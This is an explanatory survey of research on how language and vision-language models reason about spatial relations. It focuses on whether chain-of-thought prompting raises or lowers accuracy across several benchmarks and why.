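Models have done worse on everyday scenarios than on formal questions. *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Reason About Cardinal Directions* (2024) found that no model was reliable on its harder set of questions. A follow-up, *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models* (2025), tested 28 models and found that even newer reasoning models got some questions wrong.

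### When one chain isn't enough

A list of three possible relations can be a correct answer to a composition question, but real problems often include a second route that narrows the list. Suppose the field from the earlier example also partly overlaps a wood that is completely separate from the reserve. The wood route alone allows DC, EC, PO, TPPi or NTPPi between field and reserve, and the pond route allowed PO, TPP or NTPP. Only PO is on both lists, so the field partly overlaps the reserve.

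*Large Language and Reasoning Models are Shallow Disjunctive Reasoners* (Khalid, Nourollah and Schockaert, 2025) tests how well models reason about spatial relations when the rules are given. Each problem is a network of regions with labelled relations, and the model must find the one relation that holds between two specified regions. The prompt includes the full composition table, so the model doesn't have to remember or derive any rules. The problems vary in the number of routes between those regions that the model must combine and the number of steps in each route.

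With nine-step routes, the reasoning model o3-mini scored as follows on RCC-8, where guessing gives 12.5%:

| Routes to combine | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One | 90% |
| Two | 48% |
| Three | 30% |

Each score is based on 50 problems, so it could be off by several points, but the drop is far too big to be noise. Route length doesn't explain the drop either, since o3-mini scored 68% on two routes of only five steps, well below its score on one route of nine.

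Chain-of-thought reasoning suits problems with a single route, because the model can update one set of possibilities at each step. With several routes, it has to find them all, track a separate set for each, and then keep only the possibilities that all the sets share. Khalid and colleagues examined the written reasoning of two small open models on similar problems about time intervals, and found that the share of routes the models considered fell steeply as the number of routes grew. The smaller model even wrote less on problems with more routes, as if it had stopped early.

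Ordinary language models of up to 72 billion parameters scored close to guessing on all but the smallest problems. They had to reply with a single number, without written steps, so this result doesn't show what they could do with a chain-of-thought prompt.

Training on thousands of examples helped, mostly by teaching shortcuts. For example, if a route consists of EQ relations and one other relation, that other relation must be the answer. After training, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model identified every case of the inverse relations TPPi and NTPPi on two nine-step routes, but none of the 17 cases of NTPP. This result is another reason not to treat TPPi as inherently difficult.

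### Regions given as coordinates

The prompts so far have stated the relations outright, but maps and databases store shapes as lists of coordinates, so the model has to work out the relation itself. Ji, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation Models for Geospatial Reasoning*, gave GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and a small DeepSeek-R1 model pairs of points, lines and polygons from Madison, Wisconsin, written as text. A typical pair is a point at longitude −89.3551, latitude 43.123, and a polygon listed by its corners. The models chose among seven relations used in mapping software: equals, disjoint, crosses, touches, contains, within and overlaps.

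Accuracy, in per cent, depended on the prompt:

| Prompt | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, no examples | 42.3 | 63.2 |
| "Let's think step by step" | 44.3 | 61.0 |
| Solved examples, answers only | 47.9 | 66.6 |
| Solved examples with written steps | 46.5 | 62.7 |

Chain-of-thought prompting raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy by 2 points when the prompt had no examples, but lowered accuracy for both GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 when the prompt included them. The test had over 1,000 pairs, so the 2-point differences could be due to chance, but GPT-4's 4-point loss probably isn't. The written steps followed a textbook decision procedure that begins by checking whether the interiors of the two shapes intersect. Models often got this first step wrong, so they applied sound rules to a shape they had misjudged, and the error carried through every later step.

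Ji and colleagues counted the steps between each wrong answer and the right one on the diagram of conceptual neighbours. GPT-4's errors averaged about 1.2 steps, where 1 means an immediate neighbour. The diagram is so small that random wrong answers would often be close too, so the average means less than it seems to. The individual confusions are more informative. GPT-4 often called a point on the edge of a polygon "within" it, when the formal answer is "touches". It confused these two relations less often when both shapes were polygons.

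Neighbouring relations usually differ only in what happens at the boundary, so these errors suggest that GPT-4 got the rough arrangement right but the boundary wrong. It may have made small mistakes in comparing coordinates, or it may have used "within" in the everyday sense, in which a house on the city limits is in the city. Either would shift an answer to a neighbouring relation, so the two causes can't be told apart from the scores. Ji and colleagues lean towards the second.

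Another of their experiments supports that reading because it involved no coordinates. GPT-4 had to translate everyday descriptions of places into the formal relations. For example, the City of Shullsburg, Wisconsin, is completely surrounded by the Town of Shullsburg, but the town's legal territory has a hole where the city is, so formally the two only touch. GPT-4 consistently answered "within" for such descriptions.

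## Does step-by-step reasoning help when the scene is a picture?

Once a model has found the objects in a photograph, it often has only one relation left to work out. Two studies disagree on whether written reasoning helps with this. *Chain-of-Thought Degrades Visual Spatial Reasoning Capabilities of Multimodal LLMs* (Kancheti, Kanade et al., 2026) compared two prompts on thirteen benchmarks and found that asking for reasoning usually lowered a model's score by a few points. *Understanding Space Is Rocket Science* (Hoehing, Rushe et al., 2025) found that it raised GPT-4o's score from 0.19 to 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1. Both studies included GPT-4o, so the choice of models can't fully explain the disagreement.

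### Small losses on thirteen benchmarks

The published version of Kancheti and colleagues' paper covers 21 models, up from 17 in the earlier version. Eight are open VLMs with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Eight more are reasoning models that other groups built on one of those VLMs, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The last five are GPT models. Seven of the benchmarks mostly use single images and flat relations such as left and above, and six involve depth, several views of a scene, or movement. All the questions are multiple choice.

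The base prompt describes the model as a spatial-reasoning assistant and adds: "The user asks a question, and the Assistant solves it." It neither asks for reasoning nor forbids it. The CoT prompt adds an instruction to write out the thinking process and then the final answer, each in its own pair of tags. In both conditions, the question ends by asking for the letter and text of the correct option. A small language model matched each reply to one of the options, and replies that named no option scored zero.

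The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over the thirteen benchmarks. Guessing would average 38.8%.

| Model | Base prompt | CoT prompt | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 58.52 | 55.95 | −2.57 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 62.68 | 59.68 | −3.00 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 67.11 | 64.50 | −2.61 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 66.07 | 65.43 | −0.64 |
| InternVL3-8B | 42.81 | 42.23 | −0.58 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 66.39 | 61.91 | −4.48 |
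| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 38.33 | 37.18 | −1.15 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 65.35 | 62.26 | −3.09 |
| GPT-4o | 65.05 | 65.55 | +0.50 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 67.40 | 67.79 | +0.39 |
| GPT-5 | 69.65 | 69.00 | −0.65 |
| GPT-5-mini | 69.78 | 69.86 | +0.08 |
| GPT-5-nano | 61.86 | 60.63 | −1.23 |

All eight open models did worse with the CoT prompt. Kancheti and colleagues put the average loss at 3 points, but the eight losses in the table average 2.3. The 3-point figure matches Qwen2.5-VL-7B's loss. LLaVA-1.6-7B scored below chance with either prompt and InternVL3-8B only a few points above it, so their scores had little room to fall and their small losses don't mean much.

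Qwen2.5-VL-7B did better with the CoT prompt on only two benchmarks. On 3DSRBench, which asks about the real positions of objects in a photographed scene, accuracy rose from 55.4% to 57.1%. On MMSI-Bench, whose questions span several images, it rose from 26.9% to 27.5%, but guessing would give 25%, so that gain isn't meaningful. Accuracy fell most on CV-Bench 3D, a test of depth and relative distance, from 83.8% to 76.1%, and next most on RealWorldQA, from 69.0% to 63.1%.

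The gain on 3DSRBench is probably real, since the benchmark has about 5,200 questions and all four Qwen models in the table improved on it, as did GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-mini. One question is whether a crouching catcher's glove is higher than the red hat of someone in the background. Their heights in the picture don't settle the answer, so reasoning could help.

InternVL3.5-38B had the largest loss, and more than half of it comes from two benchmarks. On MindCube, which tests reasoning across several views, its score fell from 47.1% with the base prompt to 31.4% with the CoT prompt. On MMSI-Bench, another multi-view test, it fell from 30.6% to 12.7%, about half of what guessing would give. Bad reasoning alone should not push a model that far below guessing on a mixed set of questions. Many of its replies may have ended without a readable answer, so part of this loss would be a formatting failure,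 but Kancheti and colleagues do not examine the case. On the other eleven benchmarks the model lost 2.2 points on average, much like the other models.

The GPT models' scores barely changed, with three rising and two falling, all by less than 1.3 points. Most of these changes could be chance, because three of the benchmarks have fewer than 200 questions and the average therefore has a standard error of roughly half a point. GPT-5's loss shrinks to 0.1 point without MindCube, where it scored 42.8% with the base prompt and 35.7% with the CoT prompt. The GPT-5 models also reason internally before they reply, so the two prompts probably changed what they wrote down more than whether they reasoned. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and these results don't cover the leading models of late 2026.

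### Reasoning models and the model they came from

The eight open reasoning models allow a cleaner comparison because they all started as Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which other groups then trained to reason at length, in two cases specifically about space. Kancheti and colleagues gave each model the CoT prompt it was trained with. Seven scored below the 62.7% that the original model reached with the base prompt. The exception, Vision-G1, scored 63.3%, and the weakest, R1-Onevision, scored 46.9%. ViGoRL and TreeVGR, the two with spatial training, scored 60.7% and 61.1%.

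However, when the original model also had to reason, using the CoT prompt, it scored 59.7%, and six of the eight reasoning models beat that. Training seems to have recovered most of the accuracy that the original model loses with the prompt, without adding much more.

Six of the eight reasoning models also scored 0.1 to 1.8 points higher with the base prompt than with their own CoT prompt. Vision-G1 scored slightly lower. GThinker dropped by 23 points because, without its usual prompt, it often produced blank lines until it ran out of space. This output failure has no bearing on whether reasoning helps with pictures.

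The wording of the CoT prompt also matters. GThinker scored 62.5% with its own CoT prompt and 59.6% with the generic one, and Vision-G1 scored 63.3% and 62.1%, respectively. These differences are about as large as the effect the study was designed to measure.

### Large gains on contrastive pairs

Hoehing and colleagues built the RocketScience benchmark from new photographs they took in Europe and the United States. It consists of contrastive pairs, each with two photographs and two captions that differ only in how the objects are arranged. One photograph might show a chair to the left of a table and the other a table to the left of a chair. For many left/right pairs, the second photograph is a mirror image of the first. Both objects appear in both photographs, so a model can't succeed by recognizing which objects are present, or by picking the more plausible caption, because that caption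 is wrong for one of the photographs. Left and right are always from the camera's viewpoint.

There are 482 matched photographs and captions, which make 241 contrastive pairs. Each pair produces four questions:

1. Which caption fits the first photograph?
2. Which caption fits the second photograph?
3. Which photograph fits the first caption?
4. Which photograph fits the second caption?

The group score is the share of pairs for which a model gets all four right. Getting three of the four right earns nothing.

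The direct prompt asks which caption or image fits best and then says "Reply only with the number 1 or 2, nothing else." The CoT prompt tells the model to reason about the question and end with its number. Hoehing and colleagues ran the CoT prompt on only two models. GPT-4o's group score rose from 0.19 to 0.51 and Llama 4 Maverick's from 0.20 to 0.44. Reasoning models, which reasoned even under the direct prompt, scored higher. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 0.89 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.83, compared with 0.95 for people. GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, a small open reasoning model, scored 0.64.

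They ran each commercial model once to save money, but the gains are unlikely to be due to luck. In a separate check, three runs of GPT-4o with the direct prompt averaged 0.18, with a standard deviation of 0.02. With 241 pairs, a score near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.03.

Why would reasoning help so much? Hoehing and colleagues split the task into finding the objects and working out the relation between them, and tested the first part separately on the left/right pairs. They asked GPT-4o and o4-mini to draw a box around each object by giving its coordinates, and checked whether the boxes lay in the right order. The right order of boxes came out this often:

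| Model | First-named object on the left | First-named object on the right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.1% | 90.6% |
| o4-mini | 96.7% | 95.6% |

GPT-4o could nearly always locate the objects, but it did very badly on the same pairs with the direct prompt. Hoehing and colleagues conclude that its difficulty was working out the spatial relation between them. The test supports this for left and right, but they did not run it for depth or distance, where objects are harder to locate. Asking for coordinates is also a structured prompt, and a model may locate objects more carefully when it has to write coordinates than when it has to answer with a single digit.

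### What a group score means for single questions

A group score has to be converted before it can be compared with the accuracies in Kancheti and colleagues' study. If a model answers each question correctly with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, it gets all four right with probability *p*⁴, so *p* is the fourth root of the group score.

| Model and prompt | Group score | Accuracy per question, if errors are independent |
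|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, direct | 0.19 | 66% |
| GPT-4o, CoT | 0.51 | 85% |
| Llama 4 Maverick, direct | 0.20 | 67% |
| Llama 4 Maverick, CoT | 0.44 | 81% |
| o4-mini | 0.89 | 97% |
| People | 0.95 | 99% |

The conversion works well for people, since their measured accuracy was 98.5%. Each person saw only one question from any pair, so errors within a pair were unlikely to be linked.

A model's errors on the four questions may well be linked. The correct answers run 1, 2, 1, 2, so a model that always answers "1" gets half the questions right but a group score of 0. Hoehing and colleagues treat this alternation as protection against that habit, and it does keep the habit from raising a model's score. But even a mild preference for one answer then lowers the group score sharply.

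Qwen2.5-VL-72B got both caption questions right for 47% of pairs, but both photograph questions right for only 1%, when random guessing would give 25%. It most likely gave the same number nearly every time it chose between photographs. *Mechanistic Diagnostics of Spatial Lexical Bias* (2026) reports that LLaVA models are consistently biased towards the first option in spatial multiple-choice questions, while Qwen models show the least bias. So a model with little bias between written options may still be biased towards the first or second picture.

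GPT-4o's gain could therefore come from better spatial judgements or from defaulting less often to the same number. It got both caption questions right for 38% of pairs with the direct prompt and 73% with CoT, and both photograph questions for 39% and 66%. If it failed pairs only by giving the same number twice, and so got exactly one of the two questions right, its accuracy per question rose from about 69% to 85%. If its answers to the two questions were independent, accuracy rose from 66% to 85%. The gain is 16 points under the first assumption and 19 under the second, which is still large but smaller than the group score suggests.

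Strict scoring exaggerates gaps between models as well as between prompts. In *Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) rotated the answer options of each question and gave credit only if a model was right for every rotation. Under this rule, GPT-5-nano's score on the benchmark SITE fell from 71.0% to 48.0%, while GPT-5's fell only from 80.1% to 72.4%. The gap between them grew from 9 points to 24, with the same prompt and the same questions.

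The chance level of 0.17 that Hoehing and colleagues give for the group score applies to embedding models such as CLIP, which assign a similarity score to each combination of photograph and caption. A contrastive pair has four combinations, and the model succeeds if the two correct ones get the two highest scores. There are six ways to choose two out of four, so chance is one in six. A VLM that answers four separate questions, each with a 50% chance of being right, succeeds one time in sixteen, or 0.06. GPT-4o's 0.19 with the direct prompt is therefore about three times the chance level, although Hoehing and colleagues describe models without reasoning as performing at chance.

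### How the two studies differ

| | Kancheti and colleagues | Hoehing and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Thirteen existing benchmarks, some with several views or movement | 241 new contrastive pairs of photographs |
| Question | Choose a lettered option | Choose caption or photograph 1 or 2 |
| Baseline prompt | Neither asks for written reasoning nor forbids it | Demands the number and nothing else |
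| Score | Average accuracy per question | All four questions of a pair right |
| Models tested with both prompts | 21, mostly open | GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick |

Differences in model strength may explain part of the disagreement. Hoehing and colleagues warn that the gain might be specific to top commercial models. Llama 4 Maverick is a large open-weight model, and the open models in Kancheti and colleagues' table are mostly far smaller. But GPT-4o gained at least 16 points per question in one study and half a point in the other, so the studies must also differ in something besides the model.

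One possible explanation for the different results is the baseline. Hoehing and colleagues' direct prompt required GPT-4o to answer with a single digit. Kancheti and colleagues' base prompt allowed it to explain its answer, and if it often did, their study compared two kinds of reasoning. Ariel and colleagues found the same weakness in most published comparisons outside spatial reasoning. This explanation is an inference, because neither study tested GPT-4o on its own questions with the other's baseline.

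The answer format may also matter. Reasoning can correct a habit of answering "1" only in a model that has the habit, and the habit lowers scores much more on contrastive pairs than on ordinary multiple-choice questions. Neither study reports how often each model chose "1" under each prompt, which would test this explanation. *SpatiaLab* (2026) reports another effect of format, with multiple-choice scores about 23% higher than open-ended ones on its spatial questions.

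The questions also differ. RocketScience tests single relations that GPT-4o can locate, whereas several of Kancheti and colleagues' benchmarks combine views or require counting. But the results don't match even where the questions are similar. *Visual Spatial Reasoning*, one of the thirteen benchmarks, asks whether a caption states the correct relation, much as RocketScience does. GPT-4o gained 3.5 points there, from 80.9% to 84.5%, which is more than its average gain but much less than 16 points. It gained 3.1 points on CV-Bench 2D and lost 3.6 on BLINK.

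### A stricter baseline on harder questions

Wang, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *SpatialViz-Bench*, tested open and commercial models on the same questions, changing only the prompt. The 1,180 questions, most of them generated by a program, cover tasks such as working out how an object looks after a rotation, which flat pattern folds into a given cube, and how many blocks a stack contains. The baseline prompt required a single-letter answer. They excluded models that could not reliably comply and models built for extended reasoning, such as o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

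Of the fourteen open models tested with both prompts, twelve did worse with CoT, one stayed the same and one gained 0.6 points. Only some of the losses were statistically significant. The average loss was 3.2 points, close to what Kancheti and colleagues found with different questions and a looser baseline. But these models mostly scored only 29% to 35% when answering directly, and guessing gives 25.1%, so the CoT prompt mainly pushed weak scores closer to guessing.

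The commercial models split:

| Model | Direct answer | CoT prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26.9% | 32.5% |
| GPT-4o | 30.8% | 31.1% |
| Doubao 1.5 Vision Pro | 37.5% | 33.3% |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 36.1% | 32.0% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that CoT helps strong commercial models and harms open ones. Their evidence for the commercial models is weaker, since only one of the four clearly gained and two lost about 4 points. Claude's gain also depended on the wording of the prompt. With a second CoT prompt it scored 28.3%, only 1.5 points above its score for direct answers.

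A strict baseline is not enough to produce a large gain from CoT. GPT-4o had to answer with a letter alone in the baseline here, as strict a rule as in RocketScience, and CoT still gained it only 0.3 points. The gain may depend on whether the model can already extract what it needs from the picture. GPT-4o could locate the objects in the RocketScience photographs, so it had good information to reason from. In SpatialViz-Bench, Wang and colleagues classified nearly 60% of the errors of four other models as failures of perception or of imagining the transformation, and reasoning in words helps less with such errors.

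Cai and colleagues compared a uniform CoT prompt with the official prompts of eight spatial benchmarks. Five of the official prompts ask for a direct answer, and on those benchmarks the CoT prompt had no consistent effect. GPT-5's scores with the two prompts differed by at most 2.2 points on any of the eight. On SITE and MindCube, every open model with scores for both prompts did worse with the CoT prompt. On VSI-Bench, a test based on videos of rooms, the CoT prompt raised Qwen2.5-VL-3B's score from 26.5% to 33.0% but lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's from 37.4% to 29.6%. The comparison is less clean than Wang and colleagues' because the official prompts differ from the uniform one in the answer format they request, as well as in whether they ask for reasoning.

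### Losses that come from reading the answer

Some apparent losses from CoT come from how answers are scored. Li, Qiu and Xu (2026), in *Reasoning Instructions Can Break Answer Decoding in Vision-Language Models*, studied a shortcut that adds "Let me think step by step" to the question but doesn't let the model write anything. Instead, the answer is whichever option letter has the highest probability as the next word. On ScienceQA, a set of school science questions that aren't specifically spatial, this cut Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy from 80.8% to 45.5%. The model was about to start a sentence, so its probabilities for the letters were tiny, and the first option ranked highest 94% of the time.

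Letting the model write its reasoning restored its accuracy to 75.2%, 5.5 points below the direct score. The scoring program found no answer in 215 of the 4,241 replies (5.1%) and counted them as wrong. Among replies with a readable answer, accuracy was about 79%, close to the direct score, so most of the gap is not a failure of reasoning.

The shortcut can't explain the disagreement between Kancheti and colleagues and Hoehing and colleagues, because both let the models finish writing. Unreadable answers could still explain small losses. Wang and colleagues checked for this by extracting answers from three of their models' replies under two different rules, and the losses changed by at most 1.2 points. Kancheti and colleagues had a second language model, GPT-4o, repeat the scoring for one reasoning model, and the two scorers agreed almost perfectly. That agreement shows that the scorers read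 the replies the same way, but not how many replies contained no answer.

Details of the set-up can matter far more than the prompt. Cai and colleagues and Kancheti and colleagues each ran GPT-5 on 1,050 MindCube questions, using CoT prompts with nearly identical openings. GPT-5 scored 56.7% in the first study and 35.7% in the second. This 21-point gap is seven times the loss that Kancheti and colleagues attribute to the CoT prompt. On MMSI-Bench, GPT-5 scored 40.1% and 31.0%. Cai and colleagues told the model never to refuse, and GPT-5 sometimes declined to answer MMSI-Bench questions under Kancheti and colleagues' CoT prompt. But the 31.0% excludes those refusals, so they can't explain the lower score there. The amount of internal reasoning or the handling of the images may also have differed, but nobody has tested which of these caused the gaps.

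## Why can the same prompt help one model and harm another?

A chain-of-thought prompt can fix some of a model's wrong answers and break some of its right ones, and average accuracy shows only the net change. In tests by Kancheti and colleagues, for example, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy fell 3 points from about 63%. That loss could come from breaking 5% of the right answers and fixing none of the wrong ones. It could also come from breaking 23% of the right answers and fixing 30% of the wrong ones, which would change about a quarter of all answers.

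### Fixed and broken answers

Call the accuracy with direct answers *A*. Suppose that the CoT prompt fixes a share *f* of the wrong answers and breaks a share *b* of the right ones. Then:

> accuracy with CoT = *A* + (1 − *A*)*f* − *Ab*

Suppose a model has accuracy *A* without the prompt, and the prompt corrects a fraction *f* of its wrong answers but spoils a fraction *b* of its right ones. The prompt helps only if (1 − *A*)*f* is larger than *Ab*, or *f*/*b* is larger than *A*/(1 − *A*), the number of right answers the model starts with for every wrong one. That number is 1.5 at 60% accuracy and 9 at 90%, so the more accurate a model already is, the larger *f*/*b* must be for the prompt to help.

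In a hypothetical example, two models each answer 1,000 questions, and the prompt corrects 40% of each model's wrong answers and breaks 10% of its right ones.

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Right with direct answers | 500 | 900 |
| Wrong answers fixed | 200 of 500 | 40 of 100 |
| Right answers broken | 50 of 500 | 90 of 900 |
| Right with CoT | 650 | 850 |

The weaker model gains 15 points and the stronger one loses 5. With these rates the break-even accuracy, *f*/(*f* + *b*), is 80%.

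In practice, *f* and *b* differ between models. A strong model's remaining errors are probably on questions that stay hard even with reasoning, which lowers *f*, but the model may also reason more reliably, which lowers *b*. Starting accuracy alone therefore isn't enough to predict which models will improve. Measuring *f* and *b* requires each question's result under both prompts, which a table of average accuracies doesn't include.

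### Two small models on the same photographs

Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) made that comparison for two small open models in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*. Their test has 440 items, each about two objects in an everyday photograph, such as whether a dog is to the left or right of a newspaper. They asked each question twice, with the options in opposite orders, and counted an item as right only if both answers were right, so guessing scores 25%. The direct prompt required a one-word answer, and the CoT prompt asked the model to reason step by step before giving one.

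The counts below follow from the percentages that they report.

| | Qwen2-VL-2B | Gemma-3-4b |
|---|---|---|
| Right with one-word answers | 264 (60.0%) | 232 (52.7%) |
| Wrong items fixed by CoT | 115 of 176 (65.3%) | 74 of 208 (35.6%) |
| Right items broken by CoT | 48 of 264 (18.2%) | 102 of 232 (44.0%) |
| Right with CoT | 331 (75.2%) | 204 (46.4%) |
| *f*/*b* | 3.6 | 0.8 |
| *f*/*b* needed to gain | 1.5 | 1.1 |

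Qwen easily meets its threshold, but Gemma doesn't. At Gemma's rates, the prompt would help only a model that started below 45% accuracy. Gemma started with lower accuracy than Qwen and still lost accuracy, so the prompt's different effects come from how well each model reasons about these pictures rather than how much room it had to improve.

Qwen's gain is far too large to be luck. Gemma's loss is less certain. Of the 176 items whose results changed, 28 more got worse than improved. If each change had been equally likely to go either way, a gap that large would occur about one time in 25.

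The break rates are higher than they would be on single questions because the scoring rule counts an item as broken if either of its two answers goes wrong. If the two answers fail independently, Gemma's 44% break rate means that about a quarter of its correct single answers became wrong, and Qwen's 18% means that about a tenth did.

Qwen3-VL-8B, a newer model, got 434 of the 440 items right with one-word answers, so a different prompt could correct at most six errors. Cui and colleagues did not try CoT on it, but even a prompt that corrected all six would lower its score if it caused seven new ones.

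### The right observation, the wrong object

Gemma's whole net loss came from questions about above and below, where its accuracy fell from 55.9% to 38.5%. Judging from the totals, its accuracy on left and right stayed at about 51%. Ambiguity about the frame of reference is an unlikely cause, because above and below hardly depend on where the viewer stands.

Cui and colleagues read Gemma's reasoning and found that it often described the scene correctly and then gave the answer for the wrong object. In one case, the question was where the bird was relative to the giraffe. Gemma correctly wrote that the giraffe was clearly above the bird, but then answered "above" instead of "below". A model that answers in one word avoids this mistake because it never writes a sentence with the objects in the opposite order.

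This evidence is observational. Cui and colleagues don't say how many of the 102 broken items follow the pattern, and they don't explain why Qwen mostly doesn't show it. A causal test would make the model restate which object the question is about just before it answers, and check whether accuracy recovers.

### Where the positions come from

The rest of the study does contain causal evidence about how a VLM tracks which object is where, which Cui and colleagues call spatial variable binding. In the models they studied, a vision encoder turns the picture into a grid of vectors, or visual tokens, and a language model reads these with the question. They showed the models three coloured squares in a row and asked questions such as what colour the square to the left of the middle one was. While a model processed one picture, they replaced part of its internal state with the state from a different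 picture and question, and observed the effect on the answer.

Overwriting the state at the last word of the prompt did not change Qwen2-VL-7B's answer up to layer 19. From layer 20 to layer 22, it made the model switch to the square in its own picture at the position the other question asked about. After layer 22, the model gave the other picture's answer. So the model first works out a position, such as "third", and then looks up the colour there.

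Most of the information about position comes from the vision encoder, and it extends beyond the objects into the background. Cui and colleagues trained a simple classifier to read each square's position from its tokens. The classifier also detected positions in the strips of blank background above and below each square. Swapping the tokens of the left and right squares did not reliably change the answer, but swapping the whole strips did. Erasing position from the encoder's output cut Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy on this task from 100% to 60%. Accuracy stayed above the 33% expected from guessing because the language model can partly rebuild the order in its middle layers. Pixtral-12B, one of the five models, appears to build nearly all of the order there.

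The encoder processes the image without access to the question, so rewording the prompt cannot improve the signal it passes on. Written reasoning can only change how well the model uses that signal. Cui and colleagues tried to strengthen the signal by adding to every visual token the directions their classifier had learned. The table compares this with CoT on the same 440 items.

| | Accuracy | Wrong items fixed | Right items broken |
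|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B, stronger signal | 70.9% | 36.9% | 6.4% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B, CoT | 75.2% | 65.3% | 18.2% |
| Gemma-3-4b, stronger signal | 53.6% | 22.6% | 18.5% |
| Gemma-3-4b, CoT | 46.4% | 35.6% | 44.0% |

These figures use one strength for every item. When Cui and colleagues chose the best strength for each item, which requires knowing the right answer, the method fixed 54.5% of Qwen's failures and 40.2% of Gemma's. Random directions, chosen the same way, fixed only 13.1% and 9.6%, so the gain depends on information about position.

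Cui and colleagues conclude that CoT is no substitute for a stronger signal and only changes which items a model gets right. That fits Gemma but not Qwen, which did better with CoT than with the stronger signal at a fixed strength. CoT also corrected more than twice as many of Qwen's answers as it made wrong. Qwen seems to have had usable information about position that it failed to use when it had to answer in one word.

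Gemma may get a weaker vertical than horizontal signal from its encoder, which would make its above/below answers easier to disrupt. Swapping the strips in the encoder's output changed Gemma's answer when the coloured squares stood in a row, but not when they stood in a column. The vertical signal is not missing altogether, since strengthening it fixed 32% of Gemma's above/below failures in photographs, compared with 7% for random directions. Nobody has tested whether a weak vertical signal is why the CoT prompt harmed Gemma.

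### Reasoning about a blank picture

A model can also turn a right answer into a wrong one by describing things that aren't in the picture. To test for this, Kancheti and colleagues replaced every picture in their thirteen benchmarks with a plain grey image of the same size. In a second version, called No-Image++, they added the option "Cannot determine from the image" and counted only that as correct. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, with the eight reasoning models listed below the model they came from.

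| Model | Real pictures | Grey image | Grey image with "cannot determine" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, base prompt | 62.7 | 38.6 | 76.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, CoT prompt | 59.7 | 37.5 | 43.4 |
| Vision-G1 | 63.3 | 44.5 | 25.3 |
| ThinkLite | 62.6 | 42.5 | 36.0 |
| GThinker | 62.5 | 44.2 | 5.6 |
| TreeVGR | 61.1 | 41.9 | 11.4 |
| VL-Rethinker | 61.0 | 41.3 | 47.7 |
| ViGoRL | 60.7 | 43.2 | 31.0 |
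| Vision-R1 | 58.9 | 41.2 | 7.3 |
| R1-Onevision | 46.9 | 28.1 | 11.2 |

Without the extra option, guessing scores 38.8%. Seven of the eight reasoning models beat that by 2 to 6 points. Kancheti and colleagues take this as a sign that the models answer from the wording of the question and general knowledge. For example, one question asks where a cave is relative to some trees, and a model can do well by answering "below" without seeing the picture.

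But this version of the test also rewards guessing. Any reply that declined to choose scored zero, even one that correctly reported a blank image. On the OmniSpatial benchmark, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 15% with the base prompt and TreeVGR scored 40%. Some of that gap is probably because TreeVGR chose an answer more often.

No-Image++ removes this problem, and its clearest result is in the two Qwen rows. With the same model and grey images, changing only the prompt to CoT lowers the share of correct "cannot determine" answers from 76.4% to 43.4%. This is causal evidence that the CoT prompt makes this model more likely to invent an answer when the image contains no information.

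The evidence about the reasoning models is weaker because they differ in training as well as in prompts. They may also invent some details because they are following instructions. ViGoRL's usual prompt requires coordinates for the objects in its reasoning and says to choose the most relevant option if the answer is unclear. On the cave question, ViGoRL wrote that the entrance was near the bottom of the image, at (300, 450), and answered "below". The prompt for OmniSpatial also forbids replying that there is insufficient information. If Kancheti and colleagues kept that line in No-Image++, it discouraged the right answer, though on only one benchmark out of thirteen.

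The figures don't establish Kancheti and colleagues' claim that this invention causes the losses on real pictures. GThinker answered that it could not tell in only 5.6% of cases, yet it nearly matched the original model on real pictures. VL-Rethinker gave that answer in 47.7% of cases and did slightly worse than GThinker on real pictures. A clear photograph leaves a model much less to invent, and a 33-point effect on grey images came with a loss of only 3 points on real ones.

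### Reasoning that drifts away from the picture

Another possible explanation is that a model looks at the picture at first and then reasons mostly from its own text. *Look Light, Think Heavy* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues this from a comparison of 22 models, 14 ordinary VLMs and 8 reasoning models, on 12 tasks. Half of the tasks test perception and half test reasoning, with 200 to 600 questions per task. For most tasks, the direct prompt asked for only the answer, while the CoT prompt asked for an internal monologue first.

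Averaged over the ordinary models, the CoT prompt changed scores by these amounts:

| Task | Change in points |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | +6.1 |
| Comparing several images | +4.9 |
| Science | +2.9 |
| General knowledge about a picture | −3.3 |
| Drawing a box around a described object | −4.6 |
| Counting objects | −4.8 |

Spatial reasoning is one of the twelve tasks, but Jin and colleagues don't single it out as a task where nearly all models gained, where models lost, or where the effect depended on model size. The task has 200 questions from a benchmark called SpatialEval. In the example they print, the model is given a map with named places and has to count the objects northwest of a shop called Yeti Yogurt. With 200 questions, a single model's score has a standard error of about 3 points, so the test could easily miss an effect as small as the one Kancheti and colleagues found.

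The losses on boxes and counting are more informative because a model has to find objects before it can relate them. When asked how many items a picture contained, Qwen2.5-VL-7B listed seven vehicles with their colours and answered seven, but there were nine. The list was incomplete, so counting its entries gave the wrong total.

On logic and algorithmic puzzles, larger models tended to gain from CoT and smaller ones to lose, the reverse of the invented example, where the better model lost. The larger models probably also started from higher accuracy. If so, they needed a higher *f*/*b* to gain anything, so they must have fixed many more answers for each one they broke.

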